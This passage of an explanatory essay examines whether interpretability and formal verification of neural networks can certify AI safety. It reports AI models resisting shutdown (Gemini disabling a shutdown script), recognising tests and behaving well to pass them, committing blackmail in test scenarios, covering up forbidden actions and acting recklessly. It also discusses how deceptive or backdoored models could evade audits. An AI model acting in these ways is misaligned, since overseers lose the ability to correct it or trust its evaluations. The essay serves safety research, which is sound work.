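Ladner and Althoff think that the model probably causes much of this instability, because GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. It would therefore be wrong to attribute every changed feature to the autoencoder. But the 21% figure does not show how much of the instability comes from the model, because a model's activations can change a lot without changing its prediction, and the search for bad cases was not limited to real paraphrases.

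A simple example shows why a certificate needs a bound of this kind. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its refusal score is higher than its compliance score, and in a replacement model the refusal score is higher by 3. If each replacement score is proved to be within 1 of the original, the original model's refusal score is higher by at least 1, so it refuses. If the proved limit is 2, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 7, so the original model might comply. Without a proved limit, even an accurate replacement gives no guarantee. An average error, such as the 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, cannot serve as the limit because the error on the worst input may be far larger.

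An incomplete explanation can still support a guarantee, provided that any unfaithfulness has a known limit. The proofs by Gross and colleagues left part of each small network unexplained, but they allowed for the worst effect that part could have. Ladner and Althoff's bounds are a start for language models, but they apply to one layer at a time, over a box around each sentence, and their verifier does not yet scale to a whole model. A certificate about behaviour would need a limit on the error in the final output.

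Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful replacement may be incomplete, since one with too few features may never represent an unsafe concept. A small proved error would limit how much such an omission could affect the layer's output, but an auditor could not tell from that error that the unsafe concept was there.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The logical operation "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on such operations, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. They also tested two different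 algorithms as explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three units. Both scored perfectly on the standard intervention test, each in more than one place in the network.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the same in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper, proves that very different circuits can be faithful to the same behaviour. A network with n connections has 2ⁿ possible subsets of connections, so many that some must produce nearly the same output. If the model favours its answer by a clear margin, the small differences between these outputs do not change the answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not how often researchers will find them.

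*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of non-uniqueness in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Whether circuits built from features have the same problem is an open question. Standard search methods would be unlikely to reveal it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods assume a model has one mechanism for each task and return only one circuit.

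In a second experiment, Yavuz tested how many different groups of neurons could change the same answer. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where overwriting the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could sometimes each do the same. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, and was more common when the model was less sure of its answer. These results do not necessarily mean that the model has several ways of reaching an answer.

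Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid explanation, which is one difficulty in choosing between explanations. They propose a way to test whether two models share an explanation without having to state the explanation. On networks built to detect whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10, the test distinguished those that sort the list from those that count its entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest preferring explanations that are simple, predict new data and are hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. These properties are good reasons to believe one explanation over another, but they do not limit the model's error on untested inputs.

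An explanation must be faithful to support a guarantee, but it need not be unique. If a proof uses one explanation to establish a limit on the whole model's output, the limit holds however many other explanations fit. However, when several explanations fit, a mechanism's absence from one of them is weaker evidence that the model lacks that mechanism. For example, researchers might disable a circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour while another circuit, which they never found, can still produce it.

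## What do interpretability researchers say their work can establish?

Leading interpretability researchers accept many of these limits. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team helped write the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, as did Tegmark. The interpretability researchers disagree with provable-safety advocates mainly about what partial understanding is good for and whether anything better will be available in time.

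### Nanda's argument

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal workings. Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he rejects that view because he thinks it accounts for the flaws of black-box methods (those that use only a model's inputs and outputs) but not for equally deep flaws in interpretability.

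He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. One obstacle is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can find evidence of a deception circuit, but to show that a model has none, they would have to know that they had not missed one. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. He expects such problems even if models cannot deliberately hide their thoughts. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

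A commenter on the post suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this problem by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. This is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run extracted code in place of the network. Someone replied that today's replacement networks may carry over more than people realise, for instance in features whose labels don't quite match their meaning, and that many rules that make sense individually might still do something unexpected together. Running only the understood part would not address these worries, but a proof about the whole program would, for whatever the specification covers.

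Nanda recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Examiners can read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), put the same question to many copies and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Interpretability adds evidence, and it tends to fail in different situations from these methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, the simple classifiers described earlier. According to extracts in the forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he also said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system is not deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either.

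### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal after disappointing progress. The error in replacement networks showed no sign of going away, and most techniques worked poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act through software tools, where much of the worrying behaviour now appears. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several.

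Its researchers now measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for problems they expect in future ones. They try the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers concluded from its chain of thought alone, without analysing its internals, that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they rewrote the prompt so that shutdown clearly came first, the model always complied.

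In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes one of its main aims as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important code, investigators need enough evidence about that event to tell whether the model was scheming or confused, but they don't need to show that it never schemes. The team chose aims like this because it considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise.

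One critic argues in the forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this approach favours beating simple baselines over producing understanding. The team acknowledges part of this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

### Anthropic's goals and its change of priorities

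*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), described a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years, and he said Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. This is a much stronger claim than the others because it requires that no possible input succeed as a jailbreak, while a scan with a high probability of finding problems can still miss some.

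Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that in the year to December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

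Amodei's deadlines have not passed, but nobody has yet shown that interpretability can reliably detect most problems in a frontier model. Some researchers have still become more hopeful about understanding models fully. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in single neurons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older image network, but with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

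He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors of a replacement. They would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together. Early results on safety tasks are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons in open models helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

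### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well they find hidden problems by planting one in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams had to find out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Anthropic treated the exercise as practice in finding and fixing flaws, not as a check on a model it was about to release.

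Later work automated the search. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction:

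activation → description → rebuilt activation

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that the description is true as a person would ordinarily read it. The training does not explicitly reward that kind of truth. Even so, AI agents with this tool did better than agents using baseline methods at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which might contain clues to the flaw.

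In exercises like these, the investigators know there is something to find. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often they would find a problem that arose by accident, particularly one that a capable model was hiding.

### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic also uses interpretability in the audits behind its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

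Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to obtain a steering vector, a list of numbers v that represented awareness of being in a test. They then subtracted it from the activations h while the model ran:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when its awareness of the test was weakened. Anthropic learned from this that it could not rely on the 0% figure, but the true rate was not necessarily 8% either. The vector removed only part of the awareness, and steering can change behaviour through side effects. The choice of vector also mattered. Unlike the successful vector, several others did not lead the model to commit blackmail in a test scenario, even though they removed every written sign of test awareness.

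Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported measurements of this awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, internal evidence suggested that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model mentioned the possibility in its text in about 1.1% of single conversation turns, and its activations alone suggested awareness in another 6.5%. Anthropic considered the overall rate low and, together with other evidence, concluded that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

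The same audit also shows that a clean result can miss concerning behaviour. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours on about 12 lines of assessment before staff could use the model as an agent, and they found no coherent misaligned goals. But *Section 4a*, another part of the summary, reports that they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when staff began using the model under monitoring. In September 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

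Internal evidence has been more informative about particular actions. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model's internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. This makes it less likely that the model simply misunderstood, but it doesn't show how often the model will act recklessly in future.

Besides measuring whether a model is aware of being tested, auditors also need to know how that awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic reported that an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum author cheema (2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card barely estimates how much this awareness changed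 the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount a good test result.

### Interpretability as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's work, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has roughly this form. It describes specific pathways to harm, then discusses experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and capabilities that sabotage might require, such as keeping secrets.

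Interpretability can support or undermine a safety case. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment undermined a test result that a safety case might otherwise have relied on. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who uses such methods has weak grounds for a safety case that assumes the knowledge is gone.

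A clean result can also count in a model's favour. Suppose that, before any examination, there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Suppose too that an internal examination would reveal such a goal 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

As with the car's two obstacle detectors, the value of a second check depends on whether its misses are independent of the first's. If they are, a clean result from an equally good behavioural test lowers the chance from 2.2% to about 0.4%. If the test misses exactly the same models, the chance stays at 2.2%.

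The conclusion depends on the 80% detection rate, which developers can estimate only from flaws they planted or already know about. If the true rate for a goal that arose by accident is 20%, a clean examination leaves the chance that the model has such a goal at about 8%, only slightly lower than before the examination.

### Does the provable-safety critique apply to the modest aim?

The critique clearly applies to promises about every input, such as blocking all jailbreaks or showing that a model contains no deception. Nanda and his team no longer make such promises. They agree with Tegmark and Omohundro on this point, although Nanda doubts that proof will provide such guarantees either.

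The possibility that an interpretability method will miss some cases is a weak objection to using it to investigate incidents, because a well-supported finding that a model knew it was breaking a rule is still useful. Formal verification would not answer the investigators' question, because a proof that a system meets its specification does not explain why a different model misbehaved.

The critique does apply when an internal examination finds no problems and a developer treats that as a reason to release a model that might be working against the developer. Such a model could hide its goals or defeat both kinds of check at once, which would make the calculation above too optimistic by an unknown amount. Current interpretability methods can help developers estimate the risk, but they cannot provide the quantitative bound Tegmark asked for, which would have to hold against a capable adversary.

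## How far can proofs about a neural network itself go?

A bound that holds against a capable adversary has to cover every input in its stated domain, so it needs a proof. The most direct approach is to prove something about the trained network's weights without changing them. Automatic tools called verifiers can do this without any explanation of what the network's parts do. Some researchers also use these explanations to make the proofs shorter.

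### How a verifier works

A verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and tries to show that this is impossible. Take a small network that computes how far a number x is from zero:

d(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification is that d(x) is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of the specification, d(x) > 1.5. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the specification holds.
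2. It calculates bounds for each unit. Each ReLU here outputs a number between 0 and 1, so d(x) lies between 0 and 2. This does not yet rule out a counterexample.
3. It splits a ReLU into its two cases. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x.
4. It calculates the bounds again in each case. Now d(x) is at most 1 in both, so there is no counterexample and the proof is complete.

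In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting and bounding until it has ruled out every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Once it has split every ReLU, the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, which standard methods can handle exactly.

The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of these. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative in the domain, that ReLU needs no split. A single good bound can also eliminate a huge group of cases.

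Much of the progress in the field has therefore come from better bounds. The bound of 2 in the example was loose because it treated the two ReLUs separately, although they cannot both output 1 for the same x. A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When t is between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never more than (t + 1)/2, so

d(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, which completes the proof without any splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the actual ReLUs accumulate from layer to layer, so verifiers usually need both methods.

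### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One of these problems is a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A ReLU network can encode any such puzzle. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0, and

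ReLU(B − A − C)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Adding up one such term per clause gives the number of broken clauses. The inputs could also be fractions, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second sum can detect them. The statement "no input makes both sums zero" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle.

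*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical use for this encoding. The annual contest for verifiers includes 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. The organisers already know the answers, so they can catch faulty tools. Four tools got all 100 right, while a deliberately simple one gave 14 answers that counted as incorrect.

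Many computer scientists used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than NP-completeness. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to derive lower limits on the time that many other tasks need, including some forms of neural network verification. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding faster algorithms for 3-SAT, which the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) called that week's big news. Those lower limits have lost their support, but the NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis.

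This does not by itself produce a practical verifier, because an algorithm can beat 2^(cn) for every c and still be too slow to use. If one took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, a puzzle with a million variables would need about 2^50,000. The puzzles would also be very large, because describing one multiplication of two ordinary computer numbers in true-or-false terms takes thousands of variables, and a network with a million weights does at least a million multiplications. Also, today's verifiers rarely encounter worst-case problems. They succeed by exploiting features of the networks that people actually train, so a better guarantee for the hardest puzzles does not necessarily make them faster.

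### What verifiers can handle

The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys a rule for a range of flight states | 186 of 186 |
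| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 123 of 200 |

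The collision-avoidance problems show how much verifiers have improved. Some originally took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The organisers of the last two sets had removed the easiest problems, so the results understate how well the tool would do on ordinary images. On the transformers, another tool reported 200 proofs out of 200. But this set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so running a tool on it would not reveal whether the tool reports proofs wrongly.

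The difficulty of a proof depends mostly on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the stated domain, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to it. Each proof about VGG-16 covers only small changes to one photograph, which leave most of the ReLUs as they were. The proofs about control systems cover every state within the limits, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

Verifiers have hardly been applied to language. One set of specifications in the contest covers questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and questions to medical chatbots. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes using 30 numbers for each. Each specification requires the network to give the right class for every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. The best tools found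 counterexamples to 662 of these specifications and proved the other 418. The proofs apply only to the small network, not to the language model that produces its inputs.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one classifier labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks get well over 90% right. For 66.0% of the images, the label was correct and a verifier could prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not alter it. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and for 35.5% of all the images the label was correct and proven to withstand those larger changes.

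Verifiers can have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that counted as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 problems with no answers marked incorrect. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. But when a tool reports that a property holds, the contest does not yet require a proof that a separate checker could confirm, though the organisers regard this as a longer-term goal. Until then, a "holds" result is only as trustworthy as the large program that produced it, which falls short of certification in the sense used here.

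### The objection from size and rounding

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks advocates of formal verification promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything formal tools can usefully verify. He adds that treating a computer's numbers as exact real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. He still wants formal verification as one of several methods.

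His point about size is still right. A model with three billion parameters is more than 20 times as large as VGG-16, and a useful safety property would have to cover far more than slight changes to one input.

The closest work on language models still covers only narrow domains. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two of its attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer, each with its own weights) as detecting repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token if every number representing the input shifted by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other, a difference that looking at single inputs would not reveal. With shifts of up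 to 0.002, they could not prove it for either head.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantees do not cover changing even one word. For results that span several layers, they used an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no violations in the 450 cases they checked, but an estimate from samples is not a proof. They also have a strict limit on this error, but on a small test model that limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

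Rounding is also a real problem. A common format for weights keeps only about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. A network does millions of such sums, and different machines may do them in different orders.

This caused trouble in the contest, because in earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification to within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample within that tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must work exactly on a fixed reference system to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system.

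However, Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls the conclusions irrelevant. If a network meets its specification with a margin of 0.5, and rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, the property also holds on the real machine. Researchers can prove limits on rounding errors, and at least one tool in the contest, PyRAT, accounts for these errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the limits grow with the number of operations, so in a very large model they could exceed the margin.

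### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

A verifier uses little knowledge of what a network has learned. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues depend on such knowledge, and they guarantee average accuracy over all possible inputs instead of behaviour near a single input. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 small transformers described earlier, which pick the largest of four numbers.

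They first divided the network into three paths. One determines how much attention each number gets, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. Another copies the numbers that get attention to the output. The third goes directly from the last number in the list to the output and has little effect. The more of this structure a proof used, the fewer operations it needed and the less it could guarantee:

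| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 (about 34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 (about 2 million) |

The names refer to how the work grows with the range of the numbers. If the range doubles, brute force takes 32 times as many operations, and the cubic proof takes 8 times as many.

The cubic proof saves work by checking only simple lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Consider the list (5, 20, 60, 12). The attention layer outputs a weighted average, so if neither the 5 nor the 20 can change the answer from 60 on its own, no mixture of the two can. The proof therefore only needs to check lists such as (5, 5, 60, 12) and (20, 20, 60, 12). It also assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers, because order hardly matters according to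 the explanation.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately and adding up the results. But these worst cases may never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 0. But the first part's minimum is 0 and the second's is −10, so adding them gives a lower limit of −10.

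Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before looking for the worst case. In the example, the two contributions then cancel, giving the correct limit of 0. Without this step, the guarantee from the sub-cubic proof fell from 70.2% to 34.9%. They knew where to use this step because they had learned from their explanation which quantities barely change.

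The explanation describes the attention pattern with a single direction, running from small numbers to large ones. They also found that, among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that this description fitted more closely. This gives interpretability researchers a measure of faithfulness that does not depend on which inputs they sampled, which is useful even if nobody needs the proof.

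### Errors that add up

The main obstacle to using this method on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out many small quantities that look like noise. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each adds or subtracts 0.01. If the signs are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about

√100 × 0.01 = 0.1

But a proof can't assume that the signs are independent. Unless it shows why the errors cancel, it has to allow for all 100 pointing the same way:

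100 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the network scores the right answer 0.5 above any other, the errors will almost never change its answer in practice, but the proof fails because it has to cover the worst case. The problem gets worse as networks grow. With 10,000 such errors, the typical total is 1 and the worst case is 100.

Depth adds to the problem, because later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones. If each layer could at worst triple an error, a proof about 20 layers would have to allow for the error growing by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

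Gross and colleagues tried to prove guarantees about a single-layer network whose attention pattern depends on the product of several weight matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices exactly, but that is the computation they wanted to save. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

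Apparent noise in a network sometimes has structure. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross (2024) studied networks that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The hidden units seemed to make many small, unrelated contributions. They found that each unit approximates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that together the units estimate the whole area. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an estimate, so a proof can treat the units as a group instead of checking their combined effect on every input.

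Similarly, the proofs by Wu and colleagues about rearrangements of five objects became useful only after the researchers found structure that earlier teams had overlooked. Both follow-ups deal with small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks. No comparably simple rule defines the right answer for a language model, and researchers may find less hidden structure of this kind in one.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

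Proofs can also support explanations of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find circuits that provably behave like the whole network. The method gives the network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen amount δ everywhere in the domain.

The result depends on the values given to the parts outside the circuit. Researchers usually set them to zero or to an average value. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that the circuit gives nearly the same output for any values that an input in the domain could produce in those parts. In tests on image networks, circuits from the usual sampling methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, whereas the new circuits came with guarantees.

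Some proofs also concern how small a circuit is. Removing parts one at a time until none can go does not always give the smallest circuit. Suppose three parts output A, B and B, and the network's answer is true when an odd number of them are true. The two Bs always cancel, so the answer is simply A. Removing one B makes the circuit incorrect, but removing both leaves it correct, so a search that removes one part at a time stops with all three. Even that search may need a number of verifier runs proportional to the square of the number of parts, which could be around a million runs for a network with 1,000 parts.

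Such a circuit helps with certification in the same way as a replacement network with a proved error limit, because properties that hold for the circuit with enough margin also hold for the original network. But the verifier has to analyse the full network to prove that they carry over, so the limits on size still apply. The guarantees for image networks apply to regions around chosen images, as in most of the contest.

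### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed dropping the requirement for worst-case proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Gross and colleagues suggest that this approach might address compounding errors.

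If each of the 100 errors of 0.01 is as likely to be harmful as not, a heuristic argument gives a typical total of 0.1. The total reaches the margin of 0.5 in the harmful direction only if at least 75 of the errors are harmful, and the estimated chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million. Ordinary testing would need millions of samples to detect a failure that rare. If someone then shows that 50 of the errors always have the same sign, the estimate has to change, because those errors alone add up to 0.5.

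Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong after later discoveries, because it accounts only for the correlations that people have noticed so far. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a general method for making such arguments exists. Even with one, the probability would apply to inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, not to inputs that an adversary had searched for. A backdoor planted during training would be a correlation that a heuristic argument could miss.

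## Why rewrite a network as code instead of verifying the network?

Proofs about a network's weights take a lot of computation because they have to track every small deviation in the network or assume the worst about it. Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid this by running verified code in place of the network.

### What neural networks are good at

Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the success of neural networks to how they learn, not how they run. A network is differentiable, which means roughly that a small change in a weight causes a small change in the output that a computer can calculate in advance. Take the earlier network with one weight slightly wrong, and write w for that weight:

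g(a, b) = ReLU(wa − b) + b

For the pair (10, 0), the output is 10w and should be 10, so the squared error is (10w − 10)². When w is 1.01, the squared error is 0.01 and its slope is 20(10w − 10) = 2. The slope is positive, so lowering w slightly will reduce the error. Training adjusts all the weights in this way at once.

A programmer might write the same function as "if a > b, return a; otherwise return b". Changing > to < turns the maximum into the minimum. There is nothing halfway between the two symbols, so no gradient shows which edit would improve a faulty program, and a search may have to try exponentially many candidates.

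Gradients serve no purpose once training ends. The network is then one way to organise a large parallel computation, and conventional programs can also run in parallel on the same chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect no loss of performance when verified code replaces a network, though this prediction needs testing. Their argument shows that running an algorithm does not require differentiability, but not that everything a network has learned can take a simpler form than its weights. Developers who want to train the system further also have to go back to the network, then extract and verify the code again.

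### What makes code easier to prove

Programmers usually divide a large program into small functions, and each function can have its own specification and proof. Suppose there is a proof that the result of a function max2(a, b) is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. A program for four numbers can use this function three times:

max4(a, b, c, d) = max2(max2(a, b), max2(c, d))

The final result is at least as large as both inner results, and each inner result is at least as large as the two numbers it came from. The final result also equals one of the four numbers. This proof relies only on the specification of max2, so it holds for any implementation of max2 that meets it.

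Nested calls to max2 give an exact result at any depth. If g replaced max2, each call could add 1% to the result, so after 20 nested calls the output could be about 22% too large (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22).

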